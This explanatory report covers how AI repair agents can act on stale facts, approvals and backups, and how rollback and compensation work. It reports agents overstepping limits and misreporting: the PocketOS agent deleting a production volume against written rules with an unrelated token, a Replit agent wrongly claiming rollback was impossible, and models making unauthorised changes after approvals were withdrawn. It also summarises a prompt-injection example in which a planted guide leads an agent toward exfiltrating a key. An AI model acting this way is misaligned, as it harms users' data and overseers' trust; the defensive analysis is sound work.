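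The wording of a refusal also affects what the agent does next. Zheng, Long and colleagues gave four small models different messages after blocking an action that had become unsafe. When the message said only that the version had changed, and the agent saw an out-of-date copy of the record, it retried the same action 48.2% of the time. With the current record, the retry rate was 26.6%. It fell to 5.2% when the message also said that a required condition had failed, and to 1.6% when the message named the condition.

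Checks that run only when an agent writes miss agents that only read. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes an agent that read the first version of a ticket and passed its decision to another agent. The ticket then changed, but the first agent had written nothing, so the system had nothing to validate. This happened in 3% of sessions. Kung and Robinson had solved this by treating a query's result as a write, so it also needed validation. In a repair system, an agent that only diagnoses can tell the worker which versions of the records it read, so the worker can check them before acting.

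### The AWS outage of October 2025

A stale check can cause a large outage even in software that experts designed to be resilient. Late on 19 October 2025, DynamoDB, a database service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), failed in the Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* attributes the failure to conventional automation; no AI agent was involved.

Other programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. A program called the Planner regularly produced new plans listing the machines to which each DynamoDB name should lead. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, applied these plans independently, so that updates could continue if one copy failed. The outage developed as follows:

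1. One Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the last one applied, then began updating the names one by one. It ran unusually slowly.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every name.
3. The second Enactor started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
4. At about the same time, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional name and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start.
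5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and the main name no longer led to any machine.

The deletion also left every Enactor unable to apply another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. DynamoDB errors lasted from 11:48 pm to 2:40 am Pacific time. Problems starting new virtual machines lasted until 1:50 the next afternoon, partly because the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its leases on them. When it tried to renew them all at once, the new leases expired before it could finish.

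Each DNS update was already a transaction, so two Enactors could not corrupt an entry by writing at the same time. But the transaction did not check whether the incoming plan was newer than the one it replaced. If it had, DNS would have rejected the old plan, much as a target rejects an old fencing token. Rereading the current plan before each update would probably have worked too, because the delay was so long, but the plan could still have changed in the short time between the read and the update.

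Allowing the clean-up to delete only plans that were not in use would also have prevented the outage. DynamoDB's main name would then have pointed to an outdated list of machines, but many of them were probably still working.

The extra Enactors were meant to make the system more reliable, but they also made the collision possible. This supports Perrow's point that safety devices add interactions of their own. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide, and said it would fix the fault and add protection against incorrect plans before switching them back on.

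### Approvals that go out of date

An approval can also become stale. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, describe a team that has spent 9 credits of a daily limit of 10. Two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit. Each request is within the limit, but together they would bring the total to 11. The agents take the money from different accounts, so neither account's version number reveals the conflict. If one request waits for a person's approval, the other may use up the last credit. The system has to reserve the credit while the person decides, or check the limit again afterwards.

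An approval can also end while the object stays the same. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives an example in which an agent prepares to deploy software and the owner then withdraws permission. The software has not changed, so a version check passes and the deployment goes ahead.

Santos-Grueiro also found 17 published security advisories about approvals in three agent products: Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, the approval remained valid after something important had changed, such as the contents of an approved script. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval did not cover. In one, the user approved a command for one machine and it ran on another.

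Santos-Grueiro's CommitGate checks approvals at the moment of the write. The approval must still be in force, name the exact action and target, and rest on facts that are still current. Any earlier steps must be complete, and that branch of the work must not have been cancelled.

All this evidence must belong to the same approval. Suppose approval 3 covers version 7 of a ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and the owner gives approval 4 for that version but then withdraws it. A system that checks each item separately could allow the change because approval 3 is still in force and approval 4 names the current version, even though no valid approval covers version 8.

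If one service holds the approvals and another makes the change, a single write cannot check both. The approval service then issues a single-use permit for the exact action and version, with an expiry time. If the approver withdraws approval, the change can still go through for a short time, until the permit expires.

Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents would notice on their own that an approval had been withdrawn or a fact had changed. The prompt told them to act only while the approval and its conditions still held. In 36 runs per model with no notice of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorised change in 25 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. The agents had no way to see some of the changes, but in the 14 runs where an ordinary read would have revealed them, Sol still went ahead in eight and Sonnet in nine. Prompt notices cut the totals to one for Sol and none for Sonnet. When given a tool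 for looking up the current status, Sol used it after the approval or fact had changed in 34 runs and made two unauthorised changes, while Sonnet used it in 12 and made 22.

The protected service allowed no unauthorised changes, but this was certain in advance because the study measured results against the same rule that the service enforced. The service also refused none of the legitimate changes in that experiment, which is more informative. In separate timing tests, CommitGate took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than a direct check.

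In the full-disk example, "approved: free up space" would permit almost any action. A better approval would name the volume and its version, state that nothing is attached to it, and expire within the hour.

### Holding an action back

Some systems delay actions to gather more evidence before judging them. In *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026), the agent runs in a small virtual machine, and a monitor outside it controls every file change and network request. Fixed rules allow or refuse most of them. The monitor holds the doubtful ones while the agent continues on a private copy of the files. A second language model or a person then decides whether to allow each held action before it becomes irreversible.

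In one example, an online guide written by an attacker leads the agent to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Many legitimate guides also include such scripts, so the rules can't determine whether to allow this one, and Kairos holds the change. When the script runs in the private copy, it tries to send out a secret key. The monitor blocks the request, and the second model discards the script.

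Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. Kairos cut successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed 85.1% of its ordinary tasks, slightly more than without protection. When Kairos refused every doubtful action instead of holding it for a decision, the agent completed only 42.7%.

These results concern attacks, and Kairos does not solve the problem of stale facts. It checks where the values in an action came from and whether the task calls for the action, but not whether the outside world has changed since the agent looked. Holding an action gives the facts more time to change. If Kairos held the deletion for ten minutes and the billing job attached the volume in that time, nothing in the published design would detect it. The released request would still need a condition that the storage system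 tests as it deletes the volume.

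## Snapshots and backups taken before a change

A condition in the delete command protects the billing volume only while the billing job has it attached. If the volume is deleted at any other time, the company can recover its usage figures only from a copy.

### Four kinds of copy

Different kinds of copy survive different losses, though people call almost any second copy a "backup". A snapshot, such as the one the worker takes before acting, often stays on the same storage as the original. A backup is a copy in a separate place, such as another data centre. A replica is a second running copy, usually of a database, that receives each change within seconds and can take over if the first one fails. An agent checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's working state, meaning its conversation so far and, in some coding tools, earlier versions of the files it has edited.

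| Copy | A program deletes or overwrites data | The disk fails | Someone deletes the whole volume | The provider closes the account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Snapshot on the same storage | Survives | Lost | Depends on the storage system | Lost |
| Replica on another machine | Usually repeats the damage | Survives | Survives if it has its own volume | Lost if it has the same provider |
| Backup in a separate place | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives only with another provider |
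| Agent checkpoint | Covers only the files the tool saved | Lost if it is on that disk | No help | No help |

Replicas protect against broken machines but not against bad commands, because they repeat those commands. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) describes how Google Cloud mistakenly deleted the systems of a $124 billion Australian fund. Copies in another region did not prevent the loss, but the fund recovered because it also had a backup with a different company.

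Restoring a checkpoint resets the agent but not the systems it has changed, which is why the agent in the simulated bank paid twice.

### What a snapshot contains

Many storage systems make snapshots by copy-on-write. The system divides a volume into small blocks. To take a snapshot, it records which blocks make up the volume at that moment, without copying any data. If a program later overwrites a block, the system first saves the old version for the snapshot. Some systems instead write the new version elsewhere and leave the old one in place. A snapshot of a 500 GB volume therefore takes seconds, and if programs then change 10 GB of data, the snapshot occupies about 10 GB. Railway, a company that hosts other companies' software, bills only for the data unique to each snapshot.

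The snapshot and the live volume share every block that has not changed, so a failed disk destroys both. Deleting the original also frees no space while the snapshot still uses its blocks. In the full-disk example, the worker could take a snapshot of the billing volume, delete the volume, and find the disk still 96% full. To free the space without losing the data, it would first have to copy everything to other storage. Copying 100 GB at 100 MB per second takes about 17 minutes, but if the disk gains a percentage point every two minutes, it will be full in eight minutes. Enlarging the disk would be a better repair here, since it requires no deletion.

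A crash-consistent snapshot, taken while programs are running, contains what was on the disk at one instant, as if someone had cut the power. It doesn't include anything still in memory. Most databases can recover from this because they log each change before altering the main data, and on restarting they use the log to finish or discard incomplete changes. But the log and the data have to come from the same instant. If they are on two volumes and the worker takes the snapshots a few seconds apart, the restored database may not start.

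For an application-consistent copy, the worker first has the program finish its current task, write everything in memory to disk and hold new changes until the snapshot is done. Suppose the billing job has saved the figures for 6,000 of 10,000 customers. A crash-consistent copy taken at that point would restore without error but lack the figures for the other 4,000. For an application-consistent copy, the worker would wait until the job finished before taking the snapshot.

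During a repair, the program may already be malfunctioning. A hung database won't respond to a request to pause, and pausing a slow one makes it slower. If the pause doesn't complete within a set time limit, the worker should therefore take the crash-consistent copy and record that it did so.

### Two measures of recovery

Teams set two targets for recovery. The recovery point objective limits how much recent data is lost, measured as the time between the last usable copy and the loss. The recovery time objective limits the time between the loss and the return of the service.

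An outage at GitLab.com, a site that hosts software projects, provides real figures for both. On 31 January 2017, engineers were trying to repair a replica that had fallen behind the main database. The repair required an empty data folder on the replica, but one engineer deleted the folder on the main database instead. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) gives most of the times below, and the notes that GitLab (2017) published the next day give the time of the deletion.

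| Time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 31 January, 01:00 | The daily snapshot runs. |
| 17:20 | An engineer takes an extra snapshot to fill a test system with fresh data. |
| 23:27 | An engineer stops the mistaken deletion after a second or two. Of about 300 GB, 4.5 GB is left. |
| 1 February, 17:00 | The database is back, without its webhooks (automatic messages to other programs). |
| 18:00 | The webhooks are back and recovery is complete. |

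GitLab lost the changes made between 17:20 and 23:27, just over six hours of data, including about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts. Recovery took about eighteen and a half hours. Without the extra snapshot, which was taken for a purpose other than recovery, GitLab would have gone back to 01:00 and lost more than 22 hours of data.

More frequent snapshots would have saved data but would not have brought GitLab's site back any sooner, because most of the delay came from slow disks on the test system. GitLab had chosen those disks because they were cheap. At the roughly 60 megabits per second that GitLab reports, 300 GB should take 11 hours to copy, but it took about 18. The engineers had planned to copy a second set of files in parallel, which may explain the difference. A recovery time estimated from disk size and rated speed can be far too short.

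A team can lose less data by archiving the database's log as well as taking snapshots. It can then use point-in-time recovery, which restores the last full copy and replays the log up to a chosen moment, such as the second before a bad command. For MySQL databases, Railway archives the log every minute and keeps it for seven days, so a customer should lose only about a minute of data. GitLab was not archiving its database log in 2017.

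If a repair destroys a whole volume, restoring a snapshot taken just before the repair loses little data, because programs can't write to the volume once it is gone. But if the repair only corrupts some records, customers may keep placing orders for hours, and restoring the whole snapshot would erase those orders.

### How GitLab ran out of copies

GitLab had four ways of copying data, and most of them were useless that night.

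| Copy | Intended use | Condition on the night |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daily export of the database to another company's storage | Recovery | No exports existed. |
| Disk snapshots by the cloud provider | Recovery from disk failure | Nobody had switched them on for the database servers. |
| Replica | Taking over from the main database | Engineers had wiped it to rebuild it. |
| Daily snapshot for the test system | Testing | It worked, and so did the extra one. |

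The exports had failed because of a version mismatch. The export program ran on a server that held no database, so the installer could not detect which version GitLab used and fell back on an old one. The old version stopped with an error every time. The system sent warnings by email, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked a required signature.

GitLab had left the provider's disk snapshots off because it assumed its other backup methods were enough, which is the complacency Sagan warned about. It had also made no one responsible for backups, so nobody had tested a restore.

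Wiping the replica was a sensible first step, but it removed the copy that could have taken over, just before the engineer deleted the main database by mistake. A fresh snapshot of the main database at that point would have cut the data loss from six hours to minutes. But the engineer believed he was working on the replica, so he might have taken a snapshot of the replica and still deleted the main database. In an automated repair, one program should look up the target's identifier once and use it for both the snapshot and the change.

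Backups still fail when people need them. In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge* until 2027 because the finished edit had been lost. TV4's programme director said the production company's backup had failed. Only the raw footage survived, so editors have to cut the whole season again. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* relays a newspaper's anonymous sources, who blamed an AI agent with access to the production company's server. TV4 then investigated and attributed the loss to human error and "not AI", The Insider reports, so the case is poor evidence about agents.

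### When a snapshot counts as a separate layer

A snapshot adds a layer of protection only if it remains intact and usable after the event that destroys the data, which requires five things.

1. The snapshot is outside the blast radius of the action. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a coding agent that deleted about 48,000 of a developer's working files. The files had a version history, but it was on the same computer, and the agent destroyed the stored versions too. (The story rests on one Reddit post, which has since disappeared.)
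2. The agent's credentials cannot delete it. A different storage location doesn't help if the same account controls both. The safest arrangement lets the worker create snapshots but not remove them. Some storage services can also lock a copy until a set date, even against its owner.
3. It is recent, and the team keeps it long enough. Railway keeps daily backups for six days and weekly ones for a month. If the billing job finds its volume missing after two weeks, the daily copies from before the deletion are gone, but a weekly one still exists. For a volume that changes once a month, a copy that is a few days older is just as good.
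4. It is complete. GitLab's test system removed webhooks from its copy of the data, so engineers had to recover them separately. An encrypted volume is worthless without its key, and a database may need settings that are stored elsewhere.
5. Somebody has restored from it. A test restore means loading the copy into an isolated system, starting the program and asking a question with a known answer, such as the number of customers.

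Simple monitoring can catch some failures without a test restore. An alarm for missing or tiny backup files would have caught GitLab's problem on the first day. It would not have helped the Railway customer in mycal2's forum thread *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*. The customer had backups, but every restore produced a volume that never connected to the database. Railway recovered the data another way and said that the normal restore "was never going to work". A trial restore would have revealed this before the customer needed the data.

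A worker can't run a full test restore before every repair, since that could take hours. Instead, the team can test the procedure on a schedule, and the worker can check before each repair that the snapshot has finished, belongs to the right volume and has a plausible size. If any check fails, the worker should not make a change that needs the snapshot. Regular tests also measure how long recovery takes, and would have revealed GitLab's slow disks before it needed to recover data.

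### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the one its customers were using. The founder, Jer Crane, described what happened the next day in a post on X. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, events went as follows:

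1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it found that some credentials did not match.
2. It decided to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for an API token, a password that lets programs send commands to a service, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also permitted deletions.
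4. It sent Railway one request to delete a volume, and Railway carried out the request without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the production database. Its backups went with it, and the whole deletion took nine seconds.

The project's written rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless someone asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That fits the facts, but a model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted.

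PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. His newest customers no longer had accounts in the restored database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

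PocketOS and Railway both said that the data was restored. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane's announcement on Sunday that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, "got our data restored within 30 minutes". Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that the customer is back "with all their data". Techzine instead reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months, which matches Crane's first post, written before the recovery.

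A full or nearly full recovery is therefore much more likely, although nobody outside the two companies has confirmed it. Abdelwahab does not give the age of the restored copy, so a few hours of bookings from before the deletion could still be missing.

The restore took 30 minutes from when Cooper and Crane got in touch, but recovery took more than 30 hours from when the agent deleted the volume. Most of that time went on finding out whether a copy existed and reaching someone who could restore it. At GitLab, most of the recovery time went on copying data.

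Crane and Railway also disagree about the backups. Crane says that Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, and quotes its documentation as stating that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says that the request also triggered the deletion of linked records, which made the backups "look unavailable" to the customer. He adds that Railway keeps off-site disaster backups for all customers, whatever their settings, but he doesn't say which kind of backup Railway used for PocketOS. On either account, PocketOS could not have restored its recent backups by itself. The backups were not a separate layer of defence, because one request with one token removed both the data and the customer's access to the copies.

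Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the token. Crane says every Railway token had full permissions. Abdelwahab says tokens with narrower permissions existed, but concedes that the setup process did not make the choice clear.

Railway already had a safeguard that would have prevented the loss. When someone deleted a volume through its website, Railway waited 48 hours before removing the data, so the customer could change their mind. The agent used an older route that skipped this delay. A week later, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the same delay for deletions made by programs, and Abdelwahab says it now covers the backups too.

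The delay helps when people notice the loss quickly, as Crane did. A volume deleted on a Friday evening would be permanently gone by Sunday evening, before most offices reopen. The billing volume would also be gone long before anyone noticed, because nobody would miss it for two weeks.

GitLab's engineer and PocketOS's agent each deleted data from the wrong system while trying to fix a fault. The engineer noticed almost at once, but nearly all the data was already gone. GitLab later made it more obvious which machine an engineer is using, but it put most of its effort into recovery, reasoning that a safer delete command would prevent only one kind of accident, while a working restore helps with all of them.

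### Copies that someone else controls

PocketOS is not the only customer whose provider helped recover lost data. Fortune (2026) reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a live database holding years of course data while using Claude Code, and got it back with help from AWS support. But a team cannot count such help as a layer of defence. In docrocket-mad's forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer without backups asked for help after an accidental deletion. The first person to reply, who may not have worked for Railway, said nothing could be done. The customer then pointed to the disaster backups described in Abdelwahab's article and asked for an engineer.

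An agent can be wrong about whether recovery is possible. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes how an agent from the coding company Replit deleted Jason Lemkin's production database and told him that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked. Vanlightly concludes that the means of recovery should be outside the agent, because the confusion that caused the damage can also spoil the repair.

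Providers can also fail. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that on 20 May 2026, less than a month after the PocketOS deletion, Google Cloud blocked Railway's account and took its service offline. A Railway customer who wanted to restore a database elsewhere that day would have needed a copy outside Railway.

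## Rollback and compensation

A snapshot gives the worker a state to return to, but returning to it can do damage too, and some effects of a repair are beyond the reach of any snapshot. Suppose an agent deals with the full disk by moving the orders database to a larger disk. It creates a volume there, copies the files, points the database at the copy and emails customers that the shop may be slow for an hour. The new disk then turns out to be far too slow. The team can go back in three ways, and may need more than one of them:

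- Restore the state: load the snapshot from before the repair.
- Reverse the actions, latest first: point the database at the old volume again, then delete the new one. Deleting the new volume first would pull the files away from a running database.
- Compensate: send customers a second email, since nobody can recall the first.

Restoring and reversing both count as rollback, whereas compensation leaves the original effect in place.

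### Why an old snapshot can erase new work

By the time the team notices the slow disk, customers may have placed 300 more orders. Restoring the snapshot deletes them. Reversing the actions also loses them, unless the worker first copies them to the old volume.

*EvoUndo* (2026), an earlier paper from the UndoBench team, tested rollback on 300 tasks in which an agent changes its own supporting software. In each task, the system had to undo one change while keeping a legitimate change made after it. Restoring a full snapshot failed all 300 times. This was certain in advance, because a full restore always removes the later change, but it shows that even a perfect restore can be the wrong repair when later changes need to be kept.

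Undoing a single setting is safer but can still erase later work. Suppose an agent raises a connection pool from 50 to 100, and an engineer later raises it to 150. If the agent's undo sets the pool back to 50, it overrides the engineer. A condition in the write, "set to 50 only if the value is still 100", prevents this and leaves the decision to a person. But the condition doesn't detect other changes that depend on the setting. If the engineer left the pool at 100 and started more web servers because of the added capacity, the undo would still run and leave those servers short of connections.

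### Sagas

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga in 1987 for long-running database work. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a saga as a long transaction broken into smaller ones, each with a compensating operation that can undo its effects. In an example from *Accompanist* (2026), one service reserves a product, then another takes the payment. If the customer has too little money, the first service releases the reservation. Either every step eventually succeeds, or the system rolls back every completed step.

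Others can see a saga's unfinished work, which a single database transaction would hide. For example, if an order reserves the last item while its payment is pending, another customer may see the product as sold out and buy it elsewhere. Releasing the reservation after the payment fails does not recover that sale.

The order of compensation matters for the same reason as in the database example. The scheme in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* runs outside actions one at a time and, after a failure, compensates for them in reverse order. According to *Janus* (2026), *Atomix* instead follows dependencies in reverse, compensating for an action before the one it relied on. It should therefore be able to compensate for unrelated actions in any order.

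Compensation can also fail. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that it is a separate operation, with its own permissions and dependencies, and may not reverse every consequence outside the system. A worker with permission to charge a card may lack permission to refund it, or the customer may have closed the account. If the acknowledgement of a refund is lost, the worker cannot tell whether the refund went through, as with the original payment, and needs an idempotency key to avoid refunding twice. *Agent libOS* (2026) requires separate authorisation for any compensation.

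There is little evidence on how agents cope when compensation fails. Sah and colleagues list a fault during compensation as one of five points where a task can go wrong, but their experiments cover only three of the five and leave this one out.

The results show that a record of past actions is not enough to undo them. One method kept a journal of every action but had no compensating operations and no way to query a service to find out what had happened. It recovered in 43.9% of the trials where the fault-free run succeeded, compared with 42.8% for plain retries.

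Each operation also has to be matched with one that compensates for it. SagaLLM, an earlier system, leaves this to the language model, including the details that the compensating operation needs. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* argues that the model may get these wrong, especially after several retries have made its context more complicated. For a fixed set of repairs, an engineer can avoid this problem by writing a table of compensating operations in ordinary code in advance and testing each entry.

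### The commit rule in Stratus

The most developed rollback scheme for repair agents comes from Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*. Their system, Stratus, divides the work among four agents. Two of them detect and diagnose the fault and can only read, one carries out the repair, and one undoes it if necessary. A rule in ordinary code decides whether to keep each repair, using a number for how badly the system is doing:

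μ(s) = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × violations + w₃ × unhealthy machines

Here s is the state of the system. Violations are breaches of the service levels promised to customers, such as a maximum response time. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive. For example, with weights of 1, 2 and 3, a system with five alerts, two violations and two unhealthy machines has a severity of 5 + 4 + 6 = 15. If the whole system is down, the severity μ is infinite.

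The scheme rests on three assumptions:

1. One writer: only one agent that can change the system runs at a time.
2. Faithful undo: the undo agent restores exactly the state from before the repair.
3. Bounded length: a repair contains at most K commands. Chen, Pan and colleagues set K to 20.

Stratus records the state before the repair, runs the commands, and measures severity again. It keeps the repair if the system is still up and severity is no higher than before. Otherwise it undoes all the commands.

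From this, Chen, Pan and colleagues prove that severity never ends a repair above its starting value, b. The proof is by induction, which means showing that the claim holds at the start and that each step preserves it. At the start, severity equals b. Now suppose that it is at most b at some later point. The next step can go one of three ways:

- An agent only reads. The state stays the same, so severity is still at most b.
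- Stratus keeps a repair. The rule allows this only if severity did not rise, so it is still at most b.
- Stratus undoes a repair. Faithful undo restores the previous state, whose severity was at most b.

Severity therefore stays at or below b after every step, however many repairs the agent tries. Without the one-writer assumption, a second agent could change the system between the measurement and the decision. The limit on length restricts how long one repair can keep other writers waiting, and the inequality holds without it.

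The paper illustrates the rule with these repairs, among others:

| Repair | Severity during the repair | Decision | Severity afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move work off a faulty machine | 12 → 18 → 9 | Keep | 9 |
| Upgrade a program | 15 → 22 → 11 | Keep | 11 |
| Install a faulty software image | 15 → 24 → 30 | Undo | 15 |

### Harm that the proof leaves out

The proof covers only the states between repairs, which are the ones other agents see. Customers also experience the states during a repair. With the faulty image, severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30 before the undo returns it to 15, and anyone using the shop during that time gets worse service. The undo can't reverse a customer's failed checkout. Even the two successful repairs made things worse for a while.

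Retries multiply this harm, and Stratus allows nine per problem. If each of five failed attempts holds severity at 30 for two minutes, customers spend ten minutes with a system twice as bad as it was before the agent started. A limit of 20 commands doesn't prevent this, because a single command can bring down everything and the limit puts no bound on time. A team could add a ceiling on severity and stop the repair as soon as the system reaches it. In the faulty-image example, a ceiling of 20 would have stopped the repair at 24.

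The proof also assumes that only the agents change the system. In a live system, traffic can rise and more machines can fail while an agent is reading logs, so severity can pass b without any repair. Outside changes can also make the commit rule give the wrong result. A surge of customers during a good repair may raise severity and cause Stratus to undo the repair, and an unrelated recovery may hide the damage done by a bad repair.

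Severity includes only what the team measures. Deleting the billing volume clears the disk alert and breaks nothing that is running, so severity falls and the rule keeps the deletion. Gains can also outweigh losses. With the weights above, a repair that clears four alerts but disables a healthy machine lowers severity by one, so Stratus would keep it.

### The undo stack

Stratus undoes repairs using a stack, a list whose newest entry is always removed first. Each time the repair agent changes something, Stratus adds an entry with the command, the resource and its recorded state. To undo the repair, it works back through the list and has Kubernetes return each resource to that state. This affects only the resources the agent changed, so orders placed in the meantime are not lost.

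In the paper's example, the stack holds the deletion of a pod and two successive changes to the same service. Undoing the two service changes in the wrong order would leave the service as it was between them. The agent made all three changes within two and a half minutes. The undo came about three minutes later and took 20 seconds.

Faithful undo requires every action to be reversible, so Stratus blocks actions it cannot undo or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. This would have saved the billing figures if someone had looked for them before the backup volume was emptied. However, the move may take too long on a nearly full disk.

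Stratus also keeps the record reliable by restricting some commands. It blocks those that open an interactive session or chain several operations, so it can check each command separately. It also forbids deleting a namespace (a named section of the cluster), which would delete everything in it.

Undo here means restoring the declared configuration, so a deleted pod comes back with the same settings but without the data it held in memory. Chen, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect undo is difficult when a change involves an application's own data or outside services.

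### How much undo helps

Chen, Pan and colleagues tested whether undo makes repairs more successful by switching off parts of Stratus and running it on two sets of simulated failures, AIOpsLab and ITBench. The model was an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

| Version of Stratus | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undo and retry | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Retry without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
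| No retry | 15.4% | 11.1% |

The full system solved nine problems on AIOpsLab. It solved three when it retried without undo, and two when it had only a single attempt. Chen, Pan and colleagues explain that a failed repair leaves the system being repaired in a worse state, so the next attempt is very unlikely to succeed.

The samples are too small for exact conclusions. With 13 problems, the 95% confidence interval for the share solved runs from 42% to 87% for the full system and from 8% to 50% without undo. The result also depends on the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. The full system solved 69.2% of the problems at a temperature of zero, but between 33.3% and 56.4% at higher temperatures.

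On ITBench, undo made no difference to the success rate. In eight of the 18 problems, restarting pods cleared the alerts, so a failed attempt left little to undo. Also, 44.2% of the commands that changed the system contained mistakes that the agent could easily find and correct on its next attempt, such as naming a software image that doesn't exist. Undo may still have removed side effects that the test didn't measure.

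Across both sets, the full system solved 18 of 31 problems, retrying without undo solved 12, and a single attempt solved four. By this measure, the case for retrying is stronger than the case for undoing first. The main reason for undo, however, is to ensure that an agent that ultimately fails leaves the system no worse than it found it, and the results of both tests omit how often that happened.

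No later study appears to have repeated this ablation with a newer model. SREGym tested Stratus with newer models, but without switching off undo. Stratus performed worse there under background disturbances, which may be because its commit rule cannot distinguish the effects of a repair from other changes, but Clark and colleagues' figures don't establish the cause.

### What breaks a faithful undo

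Outside services are the clearest obstacle to rollback because the agent does not control their state. An agent can shut down a rented server it started, but the provider still charges for the hour. If the agent sent a command to a partner company's system, that company may already have acted on it.

Other automation is a less obvious obstacle to rollback. Stratus allows only one of its own agents to make changes at a time, but that rule doesn't restrict the other programs that manage a cluster. Suppose an agent raises a service from three copies to six, and traffic then grows until an autoscaler, a program that adjusts the number of copies, raises it to ten. Undoing the agent's change would cut the service back to three copies while traffic is high. Automation can also reverse an undo. Many teams keep the intended configuration in a file and run a program that enforces it. If the agent's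 change has gone into that file, the program will reapply it soon after the undo.

People cause the same conflicts, often during the incident. An engineer who sees the service failing may edit the same settings as the agent. Undoing the agent's change then erases the engineer's edit, and the engineer may not notice because they have just seen it take effect.

Data written after a change can also rule out a return to the old version. Suppose a new release of the payment program stores amounts in a new format. After an hour, the database contains thousands of records that the old release can't read, so going back to fix a slow service would break it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a recovery package for agents that update themselves, which includes the old configuration, the compatible data formats and tool versions, and any steps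 for converting data back. It also recommends testing the recovery procedure and identifying irreversible effects before switching the update on.

Each of these conflicts comes from acting on an out-of-date fact, so the remedies for stale facts apply to rollback too. The worker should hold a claim on the resource during the undo, check that the resource's version is still the one the repair produced, and stop if it isn't. Stopping leaves the bad change in place for longer, which may be the worse choice during a severe outage. A team can decide in advance which services may lose a later edit in order to recover quickly.

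### Changes that wait for approval

A change that has not yet reached the real system does not need to be undone. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that gives an agent a private copy of the files and holds messages and other outside effects in an outbox. When the agent finishes, the system checks all the changes together, then either applies them and sends the messages or discards everything. In one test, a clean-up command stayed within its permitted folder but would have deleted many files. Because the deletions were still pending, Cordon could count them and reject the whole set.

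Chen, Dong and colleagues compared this with Git, which programmers use to track file versions. They ran five scripted mistakes without a language model, with 15 trials per method. The recovery times include the failed step and a test of whether the work could continue.

| Method | Median rollback time | Median recovery time | Differences left | Work could continue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
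| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 179 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 100 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 100 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 111 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Cordon's 4.17 milliseconds is the time it takes to discard changes that were never applied, so it can't be used to estimate how long a database or a cluster would take to recover. Cordon also does much of its work before it runs a command, when it copies the working files, and this copying takes longer for larger folders. It is more useful to know how complete a rollback is than how fast it is. Git's simpler commands missed untracked files, and even its most thorough one didn't restore changed file permissions.

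Once Cordon has sent a message, it can only record that the message was sent and leave compensation to someone else. If the system crashes while a command is running, a person has to review how far the command got. *Janus* notes that Cordon's evidence on recovery is a rollback followed by a check that work can resume, and that Atomix's comes from stopping a single process at different points. Neither shows what happens when a crash takes down several machines halfway through a repair.

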